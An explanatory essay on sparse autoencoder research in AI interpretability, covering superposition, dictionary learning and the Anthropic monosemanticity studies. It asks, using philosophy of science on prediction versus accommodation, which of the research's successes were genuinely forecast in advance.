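# Which successes of sparse autoencoder research were predicted in advance?

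## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what theory is it meant to test?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a long list. Researchers hope that each part stands for one thing a person could name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. It became widely known in 2023 and 2024 through several striking results, including a version of the chatbot Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers.

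The technique is based on a theory about how networks store information. The results seem to support that theory, but how strongly depends partly on whether the theory gave anyone reason to expect those results. Judging that requires understanding what the theory claims and what the autoencoder computes.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron has a numerical value, called its activation, and the activations in one layer form a vector. In a layer of 512 neurons, each word of a text therefore corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space.

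The obvious way to interpret a layer, collecting the inputs that activate each neuron, sometimes works in image models but mostly fails in language models. In image models, researchers have found neurons that respond to curves and little else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and knowing that it is active reveals very little about what the network has detected.

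According to the theory, the right unit is the feature rather than the neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The term has been hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third definition, while conceding that it is slightly circular.

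The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that a network expresses several features at once by adding their directions:

$$x = a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + a_3 g_3 + \dots$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations, $g_1$ is the direction of one feature, and $a_1$ is the strength of that feature on the current input, which is zero when the feature is absent. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

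The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features, but an active feature then looks like faint activity in other features whose directions are not quite perpendicular to its own. If each feature is sparse, meaning that it is absent from most inputs, this interference is rare and does little harm.

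Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the tradeoff between storing more features and avoiding interference in a very small network. They built five artificial features of unequal importance, gave the network two dimensions to store them in, and trained it to reproduce the five values. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The effect depends on a nonlinear last step, the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and so removes small amounts of interference. Without that step, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

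This shows that superposition can happen, but not how much of it happens in a working language model. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, likewise calls the toy picture a conceptual map and notes that real networks contain attention, normalisation and other machinery that the toy model leaves out.

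Sparsity can also make it possible to recover the features' values from the activations, and the whole method depends on this. Five hundred activations cannot in general determine the values of four thousand features, because there are far more unknowns than equations. But if all but a handful of the features are zero, often only one combination fits. Mathematicians call the study of this problem compressed sensing. Solving it exactly is computationally intractable in the general case, so every practical method is an approximation.

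### What the autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes a value for each of a large number of units, the latents:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$ come from training. Because of the ReLU, a latent is either at zero or positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up one direction $d_i$ for each active latent, plus a constant vector $c$:

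$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The set of directions $d_i$ is the dictionary, and its size is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons mainly with a dictionary of 4,096 latents, and trained others with as many as 131,072.

Training adjusts all these numbers so as to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a very large sample of activations:

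$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on latent activity, and researchers set its weight $\lambda$ by hand. A high $\lambda$ forces more latents to zero and loses information. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating anything. The directions also need a fixed length, or a penalty that takes their length into account. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the latent values tiny and the directions long.

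The loss does not measure meaning. Researchers interpret a latent after training, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active. The loss also does not measure what the larger network does next with its activations, so Bricken and colleagues could later use the effects of latents on the model's output as a separate check.

Many papers call the latents "features", which obscures the difference between the directions a network uses and the directions an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two in its notation. It writes the network's unknown directions as $g$, and the aim is for each of them to have a close match among the learned directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers now often say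 "latent" because "feature" already has too many meanings.

### An example with two neurons and three latents

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three features: Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal text. Their directions are $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, spaced 120 degrees apart. Each neuron is polysemantic. The second neuron's activation, for instance, rises with DNA and falls with legal text.

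Suppose training has gone perfectly, so the dictionary holds exactly these directions. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions as its weights and that all offsets are zero. The table shows the results for four inputs, with latent values in the order Arabic, DNA, legal.

| Features present | Neuron activations | Latent values | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
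| DNA at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) |
| Arabic script and DNA, both at 2 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| All three at 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

The encoder recovers a single feature exactly. In the top row, it computes 2 for Arabic script and −1 for each of the others, and the ReLU removes the negative values. When two features are active, each cancels half of the other, so both latents come out at half their proper strength. The correct answer of 2, 2, 0 would rebuild the activations perfectly, but no choice of weights lets a single-layer encoder of this kind get every such case right. When all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel completely, and no method could distinguish the result from no features being active. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active together.

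The penalty matters even in the top row. Latent values of $(3, 1, 1)$ reconstruct $(2, 0)$ just as well as $(2, 0, 0)$ does, and so do infinitely many other combinations, so reconstruction alone can't decide between them. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 5 for $(3, 1, 1)$ and 2 for $(2, 0, 0)$, so training favours the code with one active latent.

The penalty also pushes latents below their true strength. If the Arabic latent drops from 2 to 1.5, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.25 while the penalty falls from 2 to 1.5. The total loss falls from 2 to 1.75, its minimum, so training will settle on 1.5 although the true strength is 2. Later designs avoid this. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on size.

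### Three claims that can fail separately

The usual argument for sparse autoencoders treats three claims as one: that features are directions in activation space, that there are more features than neurons, and that a sparse autoencoder finds these features. Any of these claims could be true while another is false, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

Word arithmetic with "king" and "queen" supports the idea that features are directions, but it would work equally well in a network with fewer features than dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the idea, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all of them are, and they report that studies have shown the strong version to be false for some models. A sparse autoencoder alone is a poor test of whether features are directions, because its decoder can only add up directions and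 so will return them whatever form the network's representations take.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, although they are the standard evidence for it. Bricken and colleagues constructed an example with one neuron that can only be on or off and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature and the network guesses evenly among the other three words when it is off, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features and the network guesses evenly between two words in either case, the loss is about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it doesn't show how many features there are. Even a large number of features does not guarantee superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition*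 (2026) makes explicit that, in the toy model, features must overlap only when the network represents more of them than it has dimensions.

Artificial data allow a direct test of the remaining claim, that the autoencoder finds the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so the data had feature directions and superposition by construction. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones, while still accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all features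 were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none. The failure therefore lies more in particular training methods and conditions than in the principle, but it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same problem in larger artificial data with correlated and hierarchical features. One design improved its reconstructions by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features.

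Finding interpretable latents is also not enough to show that a network learned the features they represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting latents scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as those from trained models, though they cannot reflect anything the network learned. One explanation they offer is that text itself has a sparse structure, which even a random network passes along. The latents from random networks tended to respond to single words or word fragments, and unlike those from trained networks, they did not grow more complex in later layers, so the latents from trained networks may still reflect learned features.

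Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still thought it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

### From toy networks to Claude

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Elhage and colleagues in September 2022, demonstrated superposition and named dictionary learning as one of three ways to extract features from it. Sparse autoencoders are one kind of dictionary learning.

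In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, followed with an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. On artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions, a simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the true directions almost completely. The team was slightly surprised, because they had thought it might reconstruct the data well but learn the wrong directions, although a mathematical proof that L1 methods can recover such directions had already been published. Their results on a small language model were too different from the artificial case to interpret with confidence.

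Two groups made the method work on language models in autumn 2023. In September, Cunningham and colleagues applied it to the open models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M and found the latents easier to interpret, on average, than single neurons or the output of older statistical methods. *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 4 October, examined a one-layer model closely and introduced the phenomenon of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows.

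In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended sparse autoencoders to a commercial system, training dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each word or word fragment. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and became the most famous case of steering, which means setting a latent to a chosen value while the model runs. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues described sparse autoencoders as a popular tool for studying the internals of language models, but also pointed to a growing number of negative results in practical use.

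## What makes a result a novel prediction?

Sharkey's team at Conjecture was slightly surprised by its success on artificial data, although a published proof had given some reason to expect it. Philosophers of science call a result a prediction if a theory implies it and nobody fitted the theory to it, and an accommodation if someone fitted or changed the theory to cover a result they already had. They have long disagreed about predictivism, the view that predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Leibniz, Whewell and Kuhn among the view's supporters, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among its opponents.

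### Lakatos on progress

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Imre Lakatos thought this too strict, because good scientists often keep theories that conflict with observations. For decades, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was slowly shifting in a way that Newton's mechanics could not explain, but they kept the theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so.

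He therefore judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, a programme is a series of theories with a common "hard core", which its scientists are unwilling to give up. Newton's hard core was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. To derive an observation from these laws, astronomers also need assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the planets, which Lakatos called the "protective belt". When an observation contradicts a prediction, scientists change the belt and keep the core, for example by supposing that an unseen planet is disturbing an orbit.

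A programme could survive any observation in this way, so Lakatos added two conditions. Each new theory in the series must predict facts that the earlier ones did not, and observation must confirm some of these predictions. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it fails either.

In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) used the return of Halley's comet as an example of progress. When Newton published his theory, the popular view was that comets were warnings from an angry God, and Kepler had a little-known theory that they moved in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets travel in ellipses and come back. Edmond Halley observed a short stretch of one comet's path and calculated when it would return. In Lakatos's account, it appeared seventy-two years later, exactly as predicted. His example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted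 that the first socialist revolution would occur in the most industrial society. When it occurred in Russia, Marxists explained the failure afterwards, but Lakatos thought their explanations led to no successful new predictions.

The theory behind sparse autoencoders has a similar structure. Its core is the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. Other assumptions surround this core, about how sparse the features are, how large a dictionary must be and which training method will find them. If an autoencoder misses a feature, researchers can blame the dictionary size or the sparsity penalty. Lakatos would have allowed this as long as the new assumptions led to further discoveries.

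He also warned against judging young programmes quickly, since some take decades to produce results. Peter Urbach, a member of his circle, unintentionally provided an example when he argued, with Lakatos's encouragement, that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn's research showed large differences in scores between generations of the same families, which heredity could not explain.

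### Three kinds of novelty

Lakatos required new facts, but a fact can be new in several senses. When Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in 1915, Mercury's orbit was new in one sense but not in another.

A result has temporal novelty if nobody knew of it when the theorist stated the theory. The shift in Mercury's orbit lacks temporal novelty, because astronomers had measured it long before Einstein stated general relativity. Yet most physicists and philosophers regard it as strong evidence for the theory. *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) reports this as one of two objections that the philosopher Alan Musgrave raised in 1974 to judging evidence by temporal novelty. The other is that a date alone has no obvious bearing on how well evidence supports a theory.

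A result has use-novelty if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if the result was already known. Elie Zahar proposed this approach in 1973, and Worrall developed it. By their account, Mercury's orbit counts as a novel prediction of general relativity because Einstein did not build the theory to fit it. Use-novelty is harder to check than the date a result became known. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) lists Mercury's orbit among the historical cases scholars still dispute, with Zahar on one side and John Earman and Clark Glymour on the other.

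Musgrave objected that use-novelty depends too much on the person. If two scientists reached the same theory by different routes, the same observation could support it for one of them and not for the other. Worrall later proposed asking whether a theorist needed the result, rather than whether anyone happened to use it. If the basic ideas behind a theory lead to it without the result, the result is use-novel even for a theorist who already knew about it. Use-novelty then depends on the theory, and the theorist's biography is evidence of whether the result was needed.

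Musgrave himself preferred to count a result as novel if a theory implies it and the theory's best current rival does not. Mercury's orbit again counts as novel for relativity, because the usual version of Newtonian physics predicts it incorrectly. But the physicist Robert Dicke and others eventually produced a version of classical physics that predicts it correctly. If that version is the rival, the orbit is no longer novel.

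Worrall's main objection to Musgrave's view concerns the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis that both Newton's theory and relativity explain without special adjustment. Musgrave's view implies that the precession does not support relativity, and seems to imply that it supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped doing so once Einstein had published. Worrall finds it more sensible to say that the precession supports both theories and therefore cannot help us choose between them. A result can thus follow naturally from a theory without giving any reason to prefer that theory to the alternatives.

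### Do predictions confirm more than accommodations?

The usual argument that they do has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence supports a theory to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false.
2. A theorist who already has a result can adjust a theory until it fits, and can usually do so whether or not the theory is true.
3. A fit with that result is therefore almost as likely for a false theory as for a true one.
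4. A theorist who does not have the result cannot adjust the theory to it, so a false theory will probably fail to fit, especially if the result is precise or surprising.
5. A fit therefore supports the theory more strongly if nobody adjusted the theory to achieve it.

Critics reply that only the logical relation between theory and evidence matters. Once someone has stated a theory, its implications are fixed, and each fact either agrees with them or does not. Two scientists with the same theory and the same data should therefore have the same confidence in the theory, whether it came before the data or after. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, uses "biographicalism" for the idea that facts about scientists' lives bear on the credibility of their theories. He reports that many philosophers reject predictivism because it implies biographicalism.

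Keynes argued that predictivism seems true anyway because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason makes the theory more credible. If they were only guessing, in his view, proposing the theory first would not make it any more credible.

The third premise also has clear exceptions. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a teacher who calculates the average of a class's test scores. The teacher's claim about the average is built entirely from the data, yet it is as well supported as a claim can be, because this procedure would almost never produce a false average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Mayo concluded that accommodation is a problem only when the procedure would have produced a fit even if the theory were false.

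Most predictivists now accept that accommodated evidence gives a theory some support. Many also accept that prediction does not add support in itself, and defend it as a sign of something else that matters. In Maher's best-known example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another announces all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory about the 100 tosses, and the same evidence supports it, but most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is 1 in $2^{99}$, so the second person is much more likely to have a reliable method.

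Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses alternate between tails and heads. The difference between the two people then almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern. In Maher's version, successful prediction is valuable because it indicates a pattern that the observer can't see.

Other defences concern mistakes theorists make when they already have the data. Peter Lipton argued that a theorist may bend a theory to fit a result without noticing how unnatural it has become. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. When they learned that some materials gain weight as they burn, some of them proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober described a similar danger, overfitting. A complicated curve can pass through every point on a graph, but it then fits the measurement errors too and will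 probably miss the next point. A successful prediction is evidence that the theorist has avoided overfitting.

A critic can reply that all these defences point to a fault in the theory, and that anyone who could see the fault would not need to know the history. Douglas and Magnus agree that prediction would matter less to someone with perfect knowledge of the theory, but they point out that no working scientist has such knowledge. A theory under development is usually incomplete, and nobody can say exactly how many adjustable parts it has.

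Elhage and colleagues gave precise results for superposition in toy networks, but nobody has a precise account of how many features a language model should have or how sparse they should be. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a new result follows from the superposition hypothesis or only fits one of several possible readings of it. A statement made before the result helps to settle this. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that data a theory was built to accommodate are in one respect more trustworthy than data it predicted, because they are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated.

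### Why rivals matter

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, shows how much depends on rival explanations. If $T$ is the theory, $R$ stands for all its rivals together and $E$ is the result, the probability of the theory after the result is:

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E \mid T)\,P(T) + P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

$P(E \mid T)$ is the probability of the result if the theory is true. The numbers in the table are invented. In each row, the theory starts with a probability of 0.5, and its rivals share the other 0.5.

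| Probability of the result under the theory | Probability under its rivals | Belief in the theory if the result appears | Belief in the theory if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

A successful forecast is neither necessary nor sufficient for strong support. In the top row, the theory made the result very likely, but the result raises belief in the theory only from 0.5 to about 0.53, because the rivals made it nearly as likely. In the middle row, the rivals give the result a probability of 0.1, and the same success raises belief to 0.9. In the bottom row, the theory gave the result only an even chance, so a careful researcher would not have forecast it. The result still supports the theory slightly more than the success in the middle row, because it was so unlikely under the rivals.

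Weak successes can add up, but slowly. Ten independent results like the one in the top row would raise belief from 0.5 to about 0.76. Ten interpretable latents from the same dictionary would raise it less, because they are not independent. If one explanation other than superposition accounts for the first latent, it probably accounts for the rest.

The same arithmetic shows the problem with accommodation without reference to dates. Suppose a theory has one adjustable setting with ten equally plausible values, and each value implies a different outcome of an experiment. Under the rival theories, all ten outcomes are equally likely. If the theory as a whole has a probability of 0.5, each of its ten versions has a probability of 0.05. The experiment then produces the seventh outcome. The seventh version rises from 0.05 to 0.5, but the other nine fall to zero, so the theory as a whole remains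 at 0.5.

Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. In one of his examples, sodium light passes through two slits and produces bright and dark bands. Physicists who already accept that light is a wave can calculate its wavelength from the bands, but the calculation gives them no reason to accept it. If they use that wavelength to predict the result of a different experiment, the prediction tests the wave theory. Similarly, if researchers choose a dictionary size because it produces sensible latents, those latents are poor evidence for the theory, but a new experiment with the same dictionary may provide good evidence.

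Colin Howson, a leading critic of predictivism, used Mercury's orbit to compare relativity with a version of Newton's theory in which the Sun is slightly flattened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* explains that this version can account for the orbit if the amount of flattening is chosen to fit it, whereas relativity implies the orbit without such adjustment. Howson concluded that the orbit supports the flattened-Sun version less because that version was less probable to begin with. Like Keynes, he thought this difference in initial probability explained the apparent advantage of prediction.

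When everyone already knows a result, its probability is 1, and the formula leaves belief unchanged. Howson proposes using the probabilities that people would have given if they had not known the result. Worrall accepts that this is intuitively appealing but considers it extremely tricky to make coherent. It is also hard to apply in practice, because someone who knows that sparse autoencoders found interpretable latents may easily believe that any theory would have led people to expect them. A random control helps because it measures how often the result appears when the theory's explanation cannot apply.

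### Four questions for each result

A novel prediction should have a dated statement from before anyone observed the result. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly collects evidence, fits her theory to it, and then publicly predicts what she has already seen. Such deception is rare, but honest researchers can also misremember what they expected. Experiments on neural networks can be quick, and papers usually report the hypothesis and the result together. An earlier publication is therefore much better evidence of a forecast than a sentence beginning "as we expected". The forecast need not come from a supporter of the theory. In 1819, Siméon Denis Poisson, an opponent of Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, showed that it implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. This seemed absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

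One test is whether the result follows from the theory as it stood when the prediction was made. Poisson derived the bright spot from Fresnel's theory, so the success clearly counted in the theory's favour. Bode's law, a formula for the sizes of planetary orbits, correctly gave the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, but no theory explained why the formula should work. When Neptune turned up far from where the formula put it, astronomers could easily dismiss the earlier successes as flukes. A researcher may also make a correct forecast because an older technique produced something similar. Such a forecast shows good judgement but provides little evidence for the theory.

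Whether a result is a novel prediction also depends on whether rival accounts predict it. Heap and colleagues suggest one rival to the usual account of sparse autoencoders, which is that latents may reflect the sparse structure of text itself. Their results with random networks suggest that this rival also predicts a high average interpretability score, and so that this result belongs near the top row of the table. Other results may belong lower down, so each has to be judged separately.

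It matters whether the test could have failed. Mayo calls a test severe if a false theory would probably fail it. She discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so finding a few did not severely test any theory. Obtaining directions from a sparse autoencoder is not a severe test either, because its decoder can only return directions. An experiment on how latents affect the model's output could have failed, because the loss does not measure those effects.

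### The possible verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Did someone state the result in advance? | Did it follow from the theory as it stood? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and borne out | Yes | Yes | The return of Halley's comet |
| Forecast and not borne out | Yes | Yes, but observation disagreed | The apparent shift of nearby stars, before 1838 |
| Unanticipated confirmation | No | Yes | Mercury's orbit, for general relativity |
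| Accommodated by changing the theory | No | Only after someone changed the theory | Weight gain in burning, for the phlogiston theory |

A forecast is confirmed only if the test could have failed. Whether rival theories also predicted the result is a separate question, which affects how much weight the success deserves. If they all did, even a precise and successful forecast deserves little. A confirming result that nobody predicted may deserve a lot of weight if no rival theory can explain it.

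A prediction that seems to have failed can later succeed. Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves around the Sun implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift without success for nearly three centuries, until their instruments became good enough to detect it in 1838. An accommodation can also lead to successful predictions. Argon did not seem to fit Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table when it was discovered, so chemists added a column. Douglas and Magnus point out that this might have looked like an excuse if the new column had not soon led to successful predictions of neon and other gases. In such a case, the later results count as forecasts even though the original result remains an accommodation.

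A single paper may need two verdicts, for instance when researchers predict that an effect will exist and then change the theory to explain its size.

### How a hope differs from a forecast

Research papers often end with suggestions for future work, and some of these later resemble predictions. For example, a paper might say that sparse methods may help to find features in larger models. This is a hope, because it gives no deadline or measure of success, and if one attempt fails, the next may still work. The paper would be making a forecast if it said that a dictionary of 4,096 latents, trained on a particular layer, would contain one latent that is active on at least 90 per cent of Arabic text and less than 1 per cent of other text, and that increasing this latent would make Arabic letters more likely in the output. A single experiment could show that claim to be wrong.

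Hopes also tend to be about methods. A paper may recommend a technique because it seems worth trying, without claiming that the theory makes success likely. If the technique then works, better training or more computing power may explain the success, rather than the theory.

The number of hopes a paper lists also matters. If it lists ten independent possibilities, each with a 30 per cent chance of coming true even if the theory is false, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will. Picking out the successful one afterwards makes the authors look more far-sighted than they were. Barnes makes a similar point about people predicting coin tosses. If the group is large enough, a long run of correct answers from one person suggests luck more than expertise.

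Many real statements fall between these extremes. Barnes treats prediction as a matter of degree, which depends on how strongly a scientist endorses the theory before having the evidence. "We expect" therefore counts for more than "it is possible that", and a stated probability or a bet would count for more still. Specificity matters too, because confidence does not make up for vagueness. If researchers said only that larger dictionaries would reveal more features, they deserve credit for forecasting an increase but not its rate. An entirely vague hope is not a forecast even if it comes true, although the result may still be an unanticipated confirmation if it follows from the theory as it stood at the time.

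## Did sparse autoencoders find the features the theory had forecast?

Any forecast of what sparse autoencoders would find should appear in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues published in September 2022. Just over a year later, Bricken and colleagues reported a detailed test of sparse autoencoders on a language model. Several researchers at Anthropic worked on both papers, so we can compare what they expected with what they found.

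### Expectations in September 2022

Elhage and colleagues were much surer of some claims about real networks than of others:

| Statement in 2022 | How firmly they put it |
|---|---|
| Training can remove superposition from real networks, at a large cost in performance | "We expect it can be done" |
| Researchers can find the features of an ordinary network after training | One of three possible approaches, and very difficult in large models |
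| Language models have features that occur less than once in a million tokens (words or word fragments) | Presumed, on the basis of one example |
| Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of neurons for each input, have less superposition | "We should expect" it |
| Superposition and polysemantic neurons occur in real networks as they do in toy ones | Likely, by intuition |
| The geometry of the toy networks carries over to real ones | Much more uncertain |

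Sparse autoencoders follow one of three approaches to superposition that Elhage and colleagues described. Researchers take a network that has superposition and search for an overcomplete basis, a set of feature directions that outnumber the dimensions. The other two approaches were to train networks without superposition, or to alter a network slightly so that the search became easier. Elhage and colleagues thought all three would work in toy networks. They foresaw that researchers would not know how many features to search for, and that in a large language model the search would also mean breaking down a table of millions of neurons by billions of examples, perhaps into something a thousand times larger.

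They did not say how interpretable the resulting directions would be or what result would count as failure, so their statement is closer to a hope than a forecast. They also cited earlier studies in which assuming something like superposition had helped to find interpretable structure, including work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues that described word embeddings as sums of a few "atoms of discourse". In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A researcher in 2022 could therefore have recommended dictionary learning because of its record, without relying on the theory. But Templeton and colleagues later wrote that the toy models, together with the growing problem of polysemantic neurons, triggered the effort to apply it.

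The claim about very rare features was more specific. Elhage and colleagues observed that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also lists four facts about real networks that agreed with its toy models. Some neurons are polysemantic, and a single layer often contains both polysemantic neurons and neurons with one clear meaning. In the image model InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows in later layers. In language models, the earliest neurons are often extremely polysemantic. The last two facts could be explained by how rare the features are. Neurons in the toy models became more polysemantic as features became rarer, and later layers of an image model plausibly detect rarer things, such as floppy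 ears rather than edges. But all four facts were already known, and the theory was developed largely to explain polysemantic neurons. The trend in InceptionV1 has the best claim to use-novelty, because the toy models would suggest it even to someone who had never examined that network.

### The forecast about networks without superposition

Elhage and colleagues were most confident that training could remove superposition. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on neuron activity removed it, although the networks then performed worse. They expected the same of real networks and were mainly unsure how much performance would suffer. Even a poor language model without superposition would have been valuable to them, because they assumed that each of its neurons would correspond to a feature. Researchers would then finally have a network whose features they knew and could use it to check other methods.

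Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had spent a significant amount of time on this approach before giving it up. They had made activity sparser and sparser, even training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic. They attributed this to the effect described earlier with one neuron and four features, where a polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. They concluded that the approach was fundamentally unworkable.

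The forecast was correct in a narrow sense, because training can remove superposition. But it was useful only if the remaining neurons each had one meaning, and that assumption was wrong. The toy networks did not reveal the problem because they were trained to minimise squared error, and by that measure neurons with one meaning can do as well as, or better than, polysemantic neurons, which have several. Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises them for giving a low probability to the word that comes next. Bricken and colleagues argue that this generally favours polysemantic neurons.

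*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a milder attempt, the softmax linear unit, which replaces the usual activation function. It increased the number of neurons with a single meaning but made other neurons less interpretable.

The failure also weakens some of the earlier evidence. Elhage and colleagues had called the agreement with known facts about polysemantic neurons their best validation. If such neurons also form without superposition, rival theories predict them too, so they are weaker evidence for the superposition hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues kept the hypothesis but described superposition as one potential cause of polysemantic neurons. In Lakatos's terms, they kept the core and gave up an assumption in the protective belt, which is acceptable if the revised programme leads to discoveries.

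### The one-layer test of 2023

The team turned to looking for an overcomplete basis. Standard dictionary learning methods had overfitted, and the team also worried that a powerful algorithm might extract features that the network itself could not use. A sparse autoencoder is weaker, and its structure is similar to the network's layers.

They trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from its 512 neurons. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. The main dictionary had 4,096, and they excluded two groups of these from their analysis: 168 that were never active in a sample of 100 million examples, and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties.

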